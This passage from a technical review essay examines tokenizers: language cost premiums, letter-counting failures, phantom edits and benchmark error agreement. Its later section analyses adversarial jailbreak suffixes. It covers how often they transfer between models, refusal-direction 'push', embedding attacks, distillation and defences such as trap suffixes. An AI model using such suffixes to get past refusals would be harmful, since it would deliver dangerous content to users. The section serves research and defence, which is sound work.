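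Neither result isolates the tokenizer, because a lack of training text can cause both a high premium and low accuracy. Plenty of training text could also hide a real effect in a language with a high premium. Somide concludes that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without expecting worse answers. But the test compared languages within one model, so it can't show what happens when developers change models.

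Comparing tokenizers on the same training data is more informative. Lopardo and colleagues, whose analysis included the TokSuite models, found that tokens per word did not consistently predict performance. Rana and colleagues' tokenizer for Indian languages uses on average 39.5% fewer tokens per word than Llama 4's. They report that this made text generation 44% faster, while benchmark scores stayed comparable. If long token sequences seriously harmed accuracy, such a large reduction should have raised the scores noticeably.

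These studies mostly used small models and clean text. In TokSuite, noise such as typos hurt performance more in other languages than in English, so a tokenizer may still affect quality in ways that ordinary benchmarks miss.

### How Claude Opus 4.7 made English more expensive

Anthropic changed Claude's tokenizer with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The company said that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. The price per token stayed the same, at $5 per million for input and $25 per million for output, so the same text could cost up to 35% more.

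Some texts exceeded that range. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7's system prompt, compared with 5,039 under Opus 4.6, an increase of 46%. The token count for a 30-page PDF rose by only 8%. The Decoder reported an average increase of 37.4% across 483 texts users had submitted to a comparison site. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports increases of 32% to 45% for real traffic on its service, but notes that discounts for repeated text offset most of the extra cost.

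Most of the increase in token counts was in English and code. The blog post *opus 4.7* (2026) describes a test in 53 languages in which the token count for English prose rose by 31%, while the counts for Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese did not change. The count for names in code, such as "getUserByEmail", rose by 51%. The blogger suspects that Anthropic removed many long English tokens from its unpublished vocabulary.

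Willison's token counts for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, published in June with the release of Claude Sonnet 5, show how this affected the premium.

| Language | Tokens, Sonnet 4.6 | Premium | Tokens, Sonnet 5 | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,356 | 1.00 | 3,341 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 3,572 | 1.52 | 4,747 | 1.42 |
| Chinese | 3,334 | 1.42 | 3,360 | 1.01 |

Chinese now costs about the same as English on this text, but only because English became more expensive. Spanish users pay a third more than before, even though their premium over English fell.

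Later models kept the new tokenizer. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 differed by no more than six tokens on each document Willison tested, and Serval found that Sonnet 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all share one tokenizer. On Serval's news articles, its French premium was 1.45, in the middle of the range for current models. But it used 84,000 tokens for the English version, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. A customer who compares only the price per token would underestimate Claude's cost by more than a third.

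## Comparing sizes, generations and reasoning modes: do the failures disappear?

Only a new tokenizer can change how many tokens a text needs, but larger and newer models often correctly answer questions that other models with the same tokenizer get wrong.

The failures can disappear in four ways. A model may learn during training which characters its tokens contain. It may spell a word out while reasoning, so that each letter becomes a separate token, or call a program to do the counting. Its developer may also train it on the question that made the failure famous. None of these changes the tokenizer, and each leaves some failures unfixed.

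| What changed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The model learned what its tokens contain | Rare tokens, and tasks that take more than knowing the spelling |
| The model spells text out while reasoning | Quick answers, long texts, and strings it can't spell |
| The model calls a program | Questions where it doesn't call one, and strings it copies wrongly |
| The developer trained it on the known example | The same question about other words |

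A higher score rarely shows which of these happened.

### Larger models with the same tokenizer

Comparing models of different sizes in a series that shares a tokenizer shows how much they can improve while the tokens stay the same. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that a short program could solve. Larger Qwen3.5 models, answering without reasoning, were better at stating how many characters a string has, with accuracy rising from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. But when asked to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the two larger models both scored 0.5%.

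The researchers also compared English words with random strings of the same length. Tokens averaged 3.2 characters in the English words but only 1.9 in the random strings, so tokenization obscures less of the random strings' spelling. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This is fair evidence that long tokens cause some of the errors, though most comparisons showed no clear difference. Larni and colleagues also report that accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. That result is harder to interpret because words with more tokens are usually longer.

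An earlier study, *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024), also found mixed results. Llama 3 70B was consistently better than Llama 3 8B at unscrambling words, but both struggled with words of 12 to 18 letters. GPT-4 Turbo was nearly perfect at naming the letter that occurs a given number of times in a word. It scored 52% at naming a letter by its position from the end, which was still the best result of any model tested.

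Some low scores in that study had little to do with spelling. Llama 3 8B scored 0% on the first of these letter tasks with no examples and 81% with three. Three examples can't teach a model the spelling of its vocabulary, so it must have already learned many of the spellings and misinterpreted the question or the answer format. Someone comparing two models on a single prompt can easily mistake this kind of problem for a tokenizer failure.

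Size did not help in every test. Datta and colleagues, whose models had to give a letter count in one step, found the same weaknesses at 9 billion parameters as at 2 billion. They looked for the parts of the model responsible by activation patching. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is", copied internal states from that run into a run with a different word or letter, and checked whether the first answer became more likely again. States from some components in the last layers made it less likely. But they used only prompts on which the model already favoured the right answer, so these components may not be what causes the wrong ones.

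In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) tested models on 19 synthetic tasks and found that character-level skills emerged suddenly and late in training. If this also holds for large models, two models with the same tokenizer could differ greatly in these skills just because one trained for longer.

A model that knows how its tokens are spelled may still be unable to use that information. When Rabe and colleagues built spelling into a small model's embeddings, its accuracy at finding letters by position rose only 5.9 points, less than half the gain in counting.

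### Typing errors

Typing errors affect far more users than questions about letters do. Chai and colleagues added them to four benchmarks covering general knowledge, truthfulness, school mathematics and programming. One version shuffled letters within words, and another inserted, deleted or replaced characters at random. GPT-4 Turbo remained accurate when the letters were shuffled, but the random changes lowered the scores of every model, whatever its size.

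The researchers blame tokenization, but they set the total chance of a random change at 30%, much higher than in most people's typing. Deleting letters also destroys information that any reader would need. The results from Altıntaş and colleagues are more hopeful, since their milder English noise did less harm to their larger models.

Developers can also train a model to handle the same text split into different tokens. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on letter tasks while the tokenizer randomly skipped some of its merges, a method called BPE-dropout. Skipping 20% of merges often improved results, for example at finding a letter by its position. Skipping 60% or more generally made results worse, perhaps because the model needed longer training to learn from such varied input.

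### How models read text one letter at a time

Larger models are also much better at reading text in tokens they rarely see. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice science questions split into their usual tokens and then into single characters. The table shows accuracy on the easier of the paper's two science tests.

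| Model | Usual tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 83.5% | 25.1% |

Within the Qwen and Gemma families, nearly all of the loss disappeared in the larger models. But Mistral 7B, which is as large as the best Qwen model in the table, fell to about the level of guessing.

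To find out how the better models manage this, the researchers looked for whole words inside them. At each layer, they compared the internal state at every character with the model's table of input embeddings and listed the five closest tokens. If *T* is the set of tokens the tokenizer would normally have produced and *P* is the set of all tokens on these lists, the recovery score for that layer is

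R = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

Suppose a question normally has five distinct tokens, but the model receives it only as letters. If four of those tokens appear on the lists at some layer, *R* is 0.8 at that layer. On the easier science test, Gemma 2 9B recovered 96.8% of the usual tokens at its best layer, compared with 69.9% for Llama 3.2 3B and 53.8% for Qwen2.5 7B at theirs.

These words could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Yang and colleagues tried removing them. For each word, they took the direction *w* of its output embedding and subtracted that component from the internal state *h* at each of the word's letters:

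h ← h − (h · w) w

In two dimensions, if *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 1). The model keeps everything in *h* except the part that points towards the word. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in early layers and hardly at all when it started late. Some of this difference would appear anyway, because a removal that starts early changes more layers.

The researchers also stopped the letters of a word from exchanging information through attention, the mechanism a model uses to combine information from different positions. Doing this in the early layers lowered both recovery and accuracy. In one example, a model read "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter and gave "Paris" a probability above 99.9%. When attention was blocked among the letters of "France" alone, Paris fell to 18%, followed by Rome at 17% and Berlin at 12%. The top answers were still capital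 cities, but the model had largely lost the information about which country was meant. This pattern of errors is more convincing evidence than the drop in accuracy, since general damage to the model would probably have produced nonsense.

Word recovery explains differences within a family better than differences between families. Qwen2.5 7B recovered fewer words than Llama 3.2 3B but lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama lost 35.8. Word recovery may also partly explain why giving a model single letters helps so little with letter counting, since the model turns many of them back into words.

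Zheng and colleagues found the same link between general ability and tolerance of unusual tokens. When text was split into single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its score on average across 20 benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. The models ranked in the same order on accuracy with normal tokens.

Single characters even improved Llama's results on some tasks. Its accuracy at finding words whose initials spell a given acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. But Llama's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, an existing benchmark of how well models understand the make-up of their tokens, so the loss of familiar tokens can outweigh the benefit of access to letters.

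A model's ability to answer fluently despite odd tokens depends on the markers that separate requests from answers in post-training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on requests and answers, then tested it on requests split into single characters. With the usual markers, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words. When they left the markers out of both training and testing, 7% were.

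A model can also answer fluently after misreading its input. In another test, the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated over 90% of words presented in unusual tokens. But when asked which of two words was misspelled, they did little better than chance at telling a correct word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling.

### Reasoning on and off

Two of the models in SyntaxBench, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, can answer with reasoning on or off, which allows a comparison with the same weights and tokenizer. Gemma did about equally well either way on the easier tasks. Qwen's accuracy at recognizing palindromes fell from 95.2% to 88.6% with reasoning on, over 800 questions. All its replies with reasoning were in the required format, so formatting doesn't explain the drop. Larni and colleagues connect the drop with earlier research on "overthinking", in which extra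 reasoning spoils an answer the model would have got right directly.

Reasoning seemed to help with long words. When models stated the length of English words with six or more tokens, their accuracy was 46.2% without reasoning and 75% with it. But the two groups contained different models, and the smallest were all in the group without reasoning, so the true effect is probably smaller.

No model could reliably extract text by position. The best result was 6.75%, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reasoning. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so spelling one out character by character could take more than 2,000 tokens, and a single mistake would shift every later position. Reasoning works best when the text is short enough to spell out, as when GPT-4o mini counted letters in short strings.

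Reasoning can't supply a spelling that the model never learned. If a model reads a glitch token as some other word, it will count that word's letters instead, however carefully it counts.

### Successive GPT and Claude models

Comparing generations of closed models is harder, because developers usually change several things at once. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are a useful pair because they share a tokenizer. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on sums without commas, so it must have learned to handle the same awkward digit groups.

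Later comparisons are less clear. GPT-4o is much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at finding letters by position, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much better than Claude 2.1 at addition, but both newer models also have new tokenizers.

A model's instructions can change between generations too. In a forum discussion of the blog post *LLMs are getting better at character-level text manipulation*, Willison pointed out that the system prompt for Claude 3.7 included an instruction to count step by step. Someone who compared Claude 3.7 with an older model in the app would have measured the effect of the prompt as well as the model. Anthropic dropped this instruction with Claude 4, perhaps because the model no longer needed it, or perhaps for other reasons.

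Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the closed frontier models of 2026 on letter tasks, with reasoning either on or off. SyntaxBench is recent, but it covers only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Claims that the best current models have solved these problems therefore rest mostly on people trying a few examples.

### Programs and famous examples

Running a program is the most reliable fix when the model does it. A single line of Python counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly every time, and the same method works on text of any length. One participant in the forum discussion hoped that OpenAI would tell its models to write a program whenever someone asks about characters.

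The model still has to call a program when it needs one and copy the string into it correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated " davidjl" as "justice", so a program it wrote to count the letters in that string might have counted those in "justice" instead, without any error message. Programs also don't prevent errors in reading ordinary text, such as a misread typo, because no one asks for a calculation. There seems to be no published measurement of how often chatbots call a program without being told to when a question needs one.

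Training on a famous example is the narrowest fix, and it may have caused GPT-5 Chat's trouble with "blueberry". Broader training works better but can still leave gaps, as it did with GPT-4o and the letter a.

### Replacing a word with itself

Other failures are easy to overlook because they don't seem related to tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked models to replace the bracketed words in news articles and leave the rest alone. The brackets marked 5% of the words in each article, not counting very common ones. Models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families, ranging from 270 million to 30 billion parameters, made over 11,000 attempts in total.

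A model sometimes replaced the word and sometimes copied it with the same tokens. In the remaining cases, it produced the same word from different tokens, which the researchers call a phantom edit. For example, a model might receive "unbelievable" as a single token and return it as un|bel|ievable, which looks the same to the user.

Phantom edits occurred at every model size, in a share that Ayoobi and colleagues call "non-trivial". Some of the larger Gemma and Qwen models replaced no more words than smaller ones in the same family. The researchers sorted the phantom edits into eight types. Three involve spaces or line breaks, and the other five involve new ways of splitting ordinary words, names, acronyms, words with prefixes, and plurals or possessives.

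In 72.2% of Gemma 3 4B's phantom edits, one token replaced another single token, usually a version of the same word with or without a space in front. The number of tokens increased in 19.7% of phantom edits and decreased in 2.3%.

Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistake a change of tokens for a change of word. The brackets could explain many cases more simply. After a space, a tokenizer normally uses the version of a word that includes the space, but after an opening bracket it uses the version without one. If a model ignores the instruction, copies the word and drops the brackets, the token changes even though the model never attempted an edit. They don't discuss this possibility. The brackets can't explain splits such as un|bel|ievable, but these were much less common in Gemma 3 4B.

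The researchers then blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0% and about 5% for every model, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. They take this as evidence that the models could already do the task but duplicate tokens interfered. But blocking the tokens that spell a word makes the word harder to copy, so the models would replace more words even if the tokenizer hadn't caused the failure. Repeating the experiment with marks that leave each word's tokens unchanged would be a better test.

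Models of up to 30 billion parameters often returned a word they had clear instructions to replace, but it is still unknown how much of this failure comes from the tokenizer.

### Are the failures passing or only getting quieter?

There is a strong case that tokenizer-related failures on ordinary words and short sums are temporary. Models with the same tokenizer improve greatly with size and training, so most of the information they need must survive tokenization. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models are less tied to their tokenizers than researchers had believed, and the gains within the Qwen and Gemma families support this.

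Scaling up helps less with text that a model rarely sees. In TokSuite's size series, decorative letters reduced the largest model's performance as much as the smallest's. Llama 3.1 70B still has thousands of glitch tokens, though GlitchPatch can repair most of them. No amount of training can recover a character that the tokenizer has replaced with a marker for unknown text.

The remaining errors also become harder to notice as they become rarer. At 95.8% accuracy, the largest Qwen3.5 model still gets the length of about one string in 24 wrong, and it presents wrong answers in the same form as correct ones. A user who has seen it succeed twenty times has little reason to check the next answer. In software that depends on exact text, such as a program that edits contracts or product codes, a rare error that goes unnoticed can do more harm than a frequent one that someone catches quickly.

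## Moving adversarial text between models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some strings of text make a model answer anyway. An adversarial suffix is such a string, found by computer search and added to the end of a request. It usually looks like nonsense. If a suffix made on one model also works on another, researchers say it transfers.

An adversarial suffix transfers when it exploits a weakness that two models share. The suffix consists of tokens chosen for one model, and another model may split the same text differently. Even so, suffixes sometimes work on models with other tokenizers and often fail on models with the same one. Transfer seems to depend more on how reliably the second model refuses and how similarly the two models represent text. No study appears to have varied the tokenizer alone, so tokenizer differences could still have a smaller effect.

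### How often suffixes transfer

In the defensive study *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), researchers made suffixes for 100 harmful requests on each of three open models, then tried them on seven other models. The table shows how often the suffixes produced a harmful answer.

| Model tested | Suffixes from Qwen2.5-7B | Suffixes from Llama 3 8B | Suffixes from Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
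| The model they were made on | 89% | 38% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2 | 3% | 16% | 2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

Vicuna and Llama 2 share a tokenizer, but adversarial suffixes transferred between them only 10% of the time. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2 also share one, and suffixes transferred from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2 only 3% of the time. Llama 3 has a different tokenizer, yet its suffixes worked on Qwen2 16% of the time. Each rate is based on 100 requests, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the difference between 3% and 16% probably isn't.

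Yi-1.5 had the highest rate of the seven models whichever model the suffixes came from, so the model under attack matters. Part of its rate may not be due to transfer, because the comparison doesn't show how often Yi-1.5 answers the same requests without a suffix.

Earlier work also found that a shared tokenizer does not ensure that adversarial text transfers. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes made on Vicuna and similar models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the test on more models and found that transfer was inconsistent. It was especially poor on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, three models trained on preferences between answers. Llama 2 has the same tokenizer as Vicuna, so its resistance must come from something else, most likely this extra training.

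Adversarial text that fools one model does not always fool another, so a second model can serve as a check. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), Llama Guard flagged 75.5% of 49 inputs that had fooled another safety classifier, and the best second classifier flagged 93.9%.

### A base model and its adapted version

Du and colleagues also tested transfer between models that are almost identical. For each of their three open models, they trained a small adapter that adds about 16 megabytes of weights and leaves the tokenizer and the original weights unchanged. Suffixes made on the base models had a success rate of zero on the adapted versions.

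This result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers trained the adapter to produce it. Part of the training steers suffix searches towards strings that don't work. Another part makes any working suffix likely to contain recognizable tokens, so that a defender can trace it. The experiment therefore shows only that a shared tokenizer does not guarantee transfer.

The researchers' definition of success also makes the defence look stronger. In their main tests, they count a suffix as a failure if it contains one of the traceable tokens, even if the model gives a harmful answer. For one type of attack, 91 suffixes made on the adapted models got harmful answers from those models, and all 91 counted as failures. Suffixes made on a base model aren't especially likely to contain those tokens, so the finding that none transferred from base to adapted models probably mostly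 reflects real failures to get harmful answers.

### Which suffixes transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for properties that predict successful transfer. They used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. A language model judged the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

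The analysis relies on a "refusal direction" inside each model. To find it, researchers average the model's internal states on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones. The more an internal state points in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. If *v* is the refusal direction, *a* is the internal state for a request, and *a′* is the state for the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

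push = a · v − a′ · v.

In two dimensions, let *v* be (1, 0). If a suffix moves the state from (4, 1) to (1, 3), the push is 4 − 1 = 3. The state also moves by 2 at right angles to *v*, and Ball and colleagues measure that movement separately.

Push was the strongest predictor of success in three of the four models. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by about 37 in Llama 2. In Vicuna, a better predictor was how strongly the request itself pointed towards refusal. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

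These figures are for suffixes moved between requests within one model. For transfer between models, the researchers report results only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 often worked on Qwen2.5, and push was again the best predictor of success. Suffixes from Qwen2.5 succeeded on Llama 3.2 so rarely that no property predicted success reliably.

Both directions involve the same two tokenizers, so the mismatch alone can't explain why one direction works much better. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama 3.2 is the more strongly aligned of the two models. A suffix that overcomes a model with firm refusals may be powerful enough to work on a less resistant one, which would also explain why Llama 3's suffixes transfer relatively well in the table.

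The study doesn't rule out an indirect effect of the tokenizer, since splitting a suffix into different tokens could weaken its influence on the model. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports that Llama 3's vocabulary contains 72% of Qwen's tokens, so this pair is also a mild test of differences in tokenization.

### Why attacks on internal states usually fail to transfer

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) compared attacks on text with attacks on a model's internal representations. The researchers wanted to explain why text attacks could move between language models while earlier studies had failed to move adversarial images between models that read both images and text.

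Their explanation starts with two models that give the same output for every input but store information differently. Suppose the first model turns an input *x* into an internal state φ(x) and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second model uses the states Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where *Q* is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so its output is also *f(x)*. Any change to the input therefore affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ to each model's internal state, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ).

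For example, let *w* and δ both be (1, 0), and let *Q* be a quarter turn. The attack changes the first model's output by 1. In the second model, Qδ is (0, 1), so the output doesn't change. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for these models' internal states, the average size of the change in the second model's output would be about 1.2% of that in the first, and half the time the change would be in the opposite direction.

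The proof doesn't settle whether different tokenizers make real models respond differently, because it assumes that the two models respond identically to every input.

Gupta and colleagues attacked eight language models by feeding in artificial embeddings directly, then tried each attack on other models with internal states of the same size. They repeated each attack five times, and the embeddings hardly ever made another model's answers more harmful. The embeddings bypass the tokenizer, so differences in how the models split text can't be the direct cause of this failure to transfer.

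The same kind of attack did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model (the original and 12 checkpoints from fine-tuning on three datasets). The average cosine similarity between their internal states, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was above 0.9 for every pair of versions, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

For text attacks, the researchers used 16 models that combine a language model with an image reader. They made each suffix on two of the models and tested it on the other 14, without images. The success rate for a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher on models built around the same language model, while sharing an image reader made little or no difference. But those models share both a tokenizer and most of their training, so the results don't show which of the two helps.

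### Similar representations and distillation

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, examined similarity across many more models. They gave 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families the same 10,329 prompts, which paired each of 313 harmful requests with each of 33 known ways of getting around refusals, such as role-play or translation. Each model answered every prompt ten times.

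To compare two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest internal states in each model. Their measure, *m*, is the Jaccard similarity of the two models' neighbour lists. If the lists share 60 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, *m* is 60/140, or 0.43.

Prompts that worked well on one model were always good candidates for working on a very similar model. Less similar pairs varied widely, and some also shared many weaknesses. Similarity and shared weaknesses were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

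This is compatible with the finding that text attacks transfer even though independent models have very different internal states, because the two studies measure different things. Rotating all of a model's internal states leaves every prompt's neighbours unchanged, so *m* stays the same, but the cosine similarity can fall to zero. Two models can therefore organize prompts in much the same way while using different directions.

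The comparison of 20 models can't separate the effect of similarity from that of the tokenizer, because models from the same family are likely both to be similar and to share a tokenizer. In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues addressed this by making models from different families more similar. They trained student models from one family on another family's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with the students' own refusals of harmful ones. In one of the three pairs, a Qwen2.5 model learned from Gemma 2, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per 100 to about 59.

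In all three pairs, attacks that worked strongly on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. The students kept their own tokenizers, so a better match between tokenizers can't explain the increase. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that something other than the tokenizer affects transfer.

The result doesn't prove that similarity was the cause, though. The researchers counted only attacks that remained strong on the student after training. If training on refusals made the student harder to attack, only the most powerful attacks would remain, and these might work better on the teacher even if the models had not become more alike.

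### Weighing the explanations

Shared training data could make models respond to text in similar ways without any copying between them. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on the same pictures, changing only the random initialization. Attacks that altered the pictures worked nearly as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made for, while attacks that altered internal states transferred much less well. In this simple case, the same data and design were enough for the picture attacks to transfer. But the experiment didn't vary the data, so it can't show how well attacks would transfer between models trained on different text.

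Distillation and similar representations partly overlap as explanations for why adversarial text transfers between models. Training a student model on its teacher's answers makes its representations more like the teacher's, and shared training data may have a similar effect.

Vocabulary overlap has the weakest support as an explanation for transfer. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) credits a shared tokenizer for better transfer from Qwen to QwQ, but QwQ is itself a Qwen model and shares much more than a tokenizer. The low transfer rates between Vicuna and Llama 2 and between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2 show that overlap isn't sufficient. An identical tokenizer isn't necessary either, since adversarial text also transfers to OpenAI's and Google's models. Overlap may still help when other conditions are right.

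*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) comes closest to isolating the effect of tokenization. It tested a defence that splits a prompt into different tokens before the same model reads it, because the researchers suspected that adversarial suffixes depend on particular combinations of tokens. Such a test can show whether a suffix needs its original tokenization to work on the model it was made for, but not how a model trained with another tokenizer would respond. Sensitivity to tokenization also depends on training. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), a small Llama model handled unusual tokenization better after fine-tuning on text tokenized in varied ways.

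A direct test of the tokenizer's effect on transfer would need models that differ only in their tokenizers. TokSuite's fourteen models come close, but they have had no safety training, so they have no refusals for a suffix to overcome. Researchers could give them all the same safety training, then measure how well suffixes transfer between models with different tokenizers and among the three Llama 3.2 runs, which share a tokenizer. If suffixes transferred much better among those three, the tokenizer would be the most likely reason.

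## Error agreement on ordinary benchmarks

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes on ordinary benchmarks, whose questions, unlike adversarial suffixes, aren't tailored to one model. A shared tokenizer can't explain most of this agreement, because models with different tokenizers also make the same mistakes. The tokenizer could still have a smaller effect, since none of the studies of error agreement seems to have included it as a variable.

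### Agreement among hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues published the largest comparison in June 2025. They took 349 open models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from a Hugging Face leaderboard. They also used 71 open and closed models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. In a separate test, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a quarter of the ratings with the researchers' own.

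When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. The chance-corrected measure *E* from the first section is 0.40 on Helm and 0.34 on Hugging Face.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair changes the agreement when the other features stay the same.

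| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | Not available |
| First model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Second model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Extra effect if both are | +0.023 | +0.026 |

On Helm, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average should agree on 74% of their joint errors, while two average models from the same company should agree on only 62%. Accuracy matters more than company on that benchmark. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company and architecture matters more than accuracy. Two average models that share both should agree on 54% of their joint errors, compared with 45% for two accurate models from different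 companies. Individuals fine-tuned many of the leaderboard's models from a few base models, so models with the same architecture often share original weights too. Models of similar size also agreed more.

The features explain 34% of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. Some of the remaining variation may come from undisclosed links between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

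Agreement like this can matter outside benchmarks. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

### Why accurate models share more mistakes

Kim and colleagues did not test why accurate models agree more. They mention research showing that different models develop similar internal representations, which could lead to similar errors. They also point out that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, and that better models in particular may pick these. An accurate model rules out the implausible options, so when it errs, it probably picks the most plausible wrong answer. Another accurate model is likely to pick the same one, whatever its tokenizer.

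Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. Suppose two strong models both miss 50 four-option questions, and on 30 of them both models gave the true answer but the key is wrong. If they agree only by chance on the other 20, they agree on about 37 of the 50, or 73%. Two weaker models might both miss 200 questions, only 20 of them because of the key. If they agree only by chance on the other 180, they agree on 80 of the 200, or 40%.

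It isn't clear how much of the agreement on these leaderboards comes from errors in the answer keys. On a different task, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. Hard questions with one tempting wrong answer probably contribute more. Consistent with this, Jo and colleagues found that much of the excess agreement shrinks once the baseline includes difficulty.

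### Calculation problems

Arithmetic benchmarks are a good place to look for tokenizer effects, because regrouping digits can change some models' answers. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems from fields such as finance, health and physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

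For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their lists of right and wrong answers. It ranged from 0.38 for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini to 0.65 for Claude and DeepSeek. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are two models' error rates and *r* is their correlation, the share of problems that both get wrong is

q₁q₂ + r √(q₁(1 − q₁) q₂(1 − q₂)).

By this calculation, Claude and DeepSeek would both fail on 42% of the problems, compared with 26% if their errors were independent. DeepSeek would therefore also fail on more than three quarters of the problems that Claude gets wrong. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini would both fail on 28%, compared with 19% if their errors were independent.

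The two least correlated models may also split numbers differently, since GPT-5 groups digits in threes and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses single digits. But this is only one pair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had low correlations with most other models too. It was also much more accurate than ChatGPT-5, and that difference alone limits their correlation to at most 0.76.

Only a third of the errors were calculation mistakes, the kind that digit tokens are most likely to cause. Another 35% were rounding or precision errors, and most of the rest came from wrong formulas or assumptions. The researchers don't report which digits were wrong, so their results can't show whether any model makes the fourth-digit error that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5.

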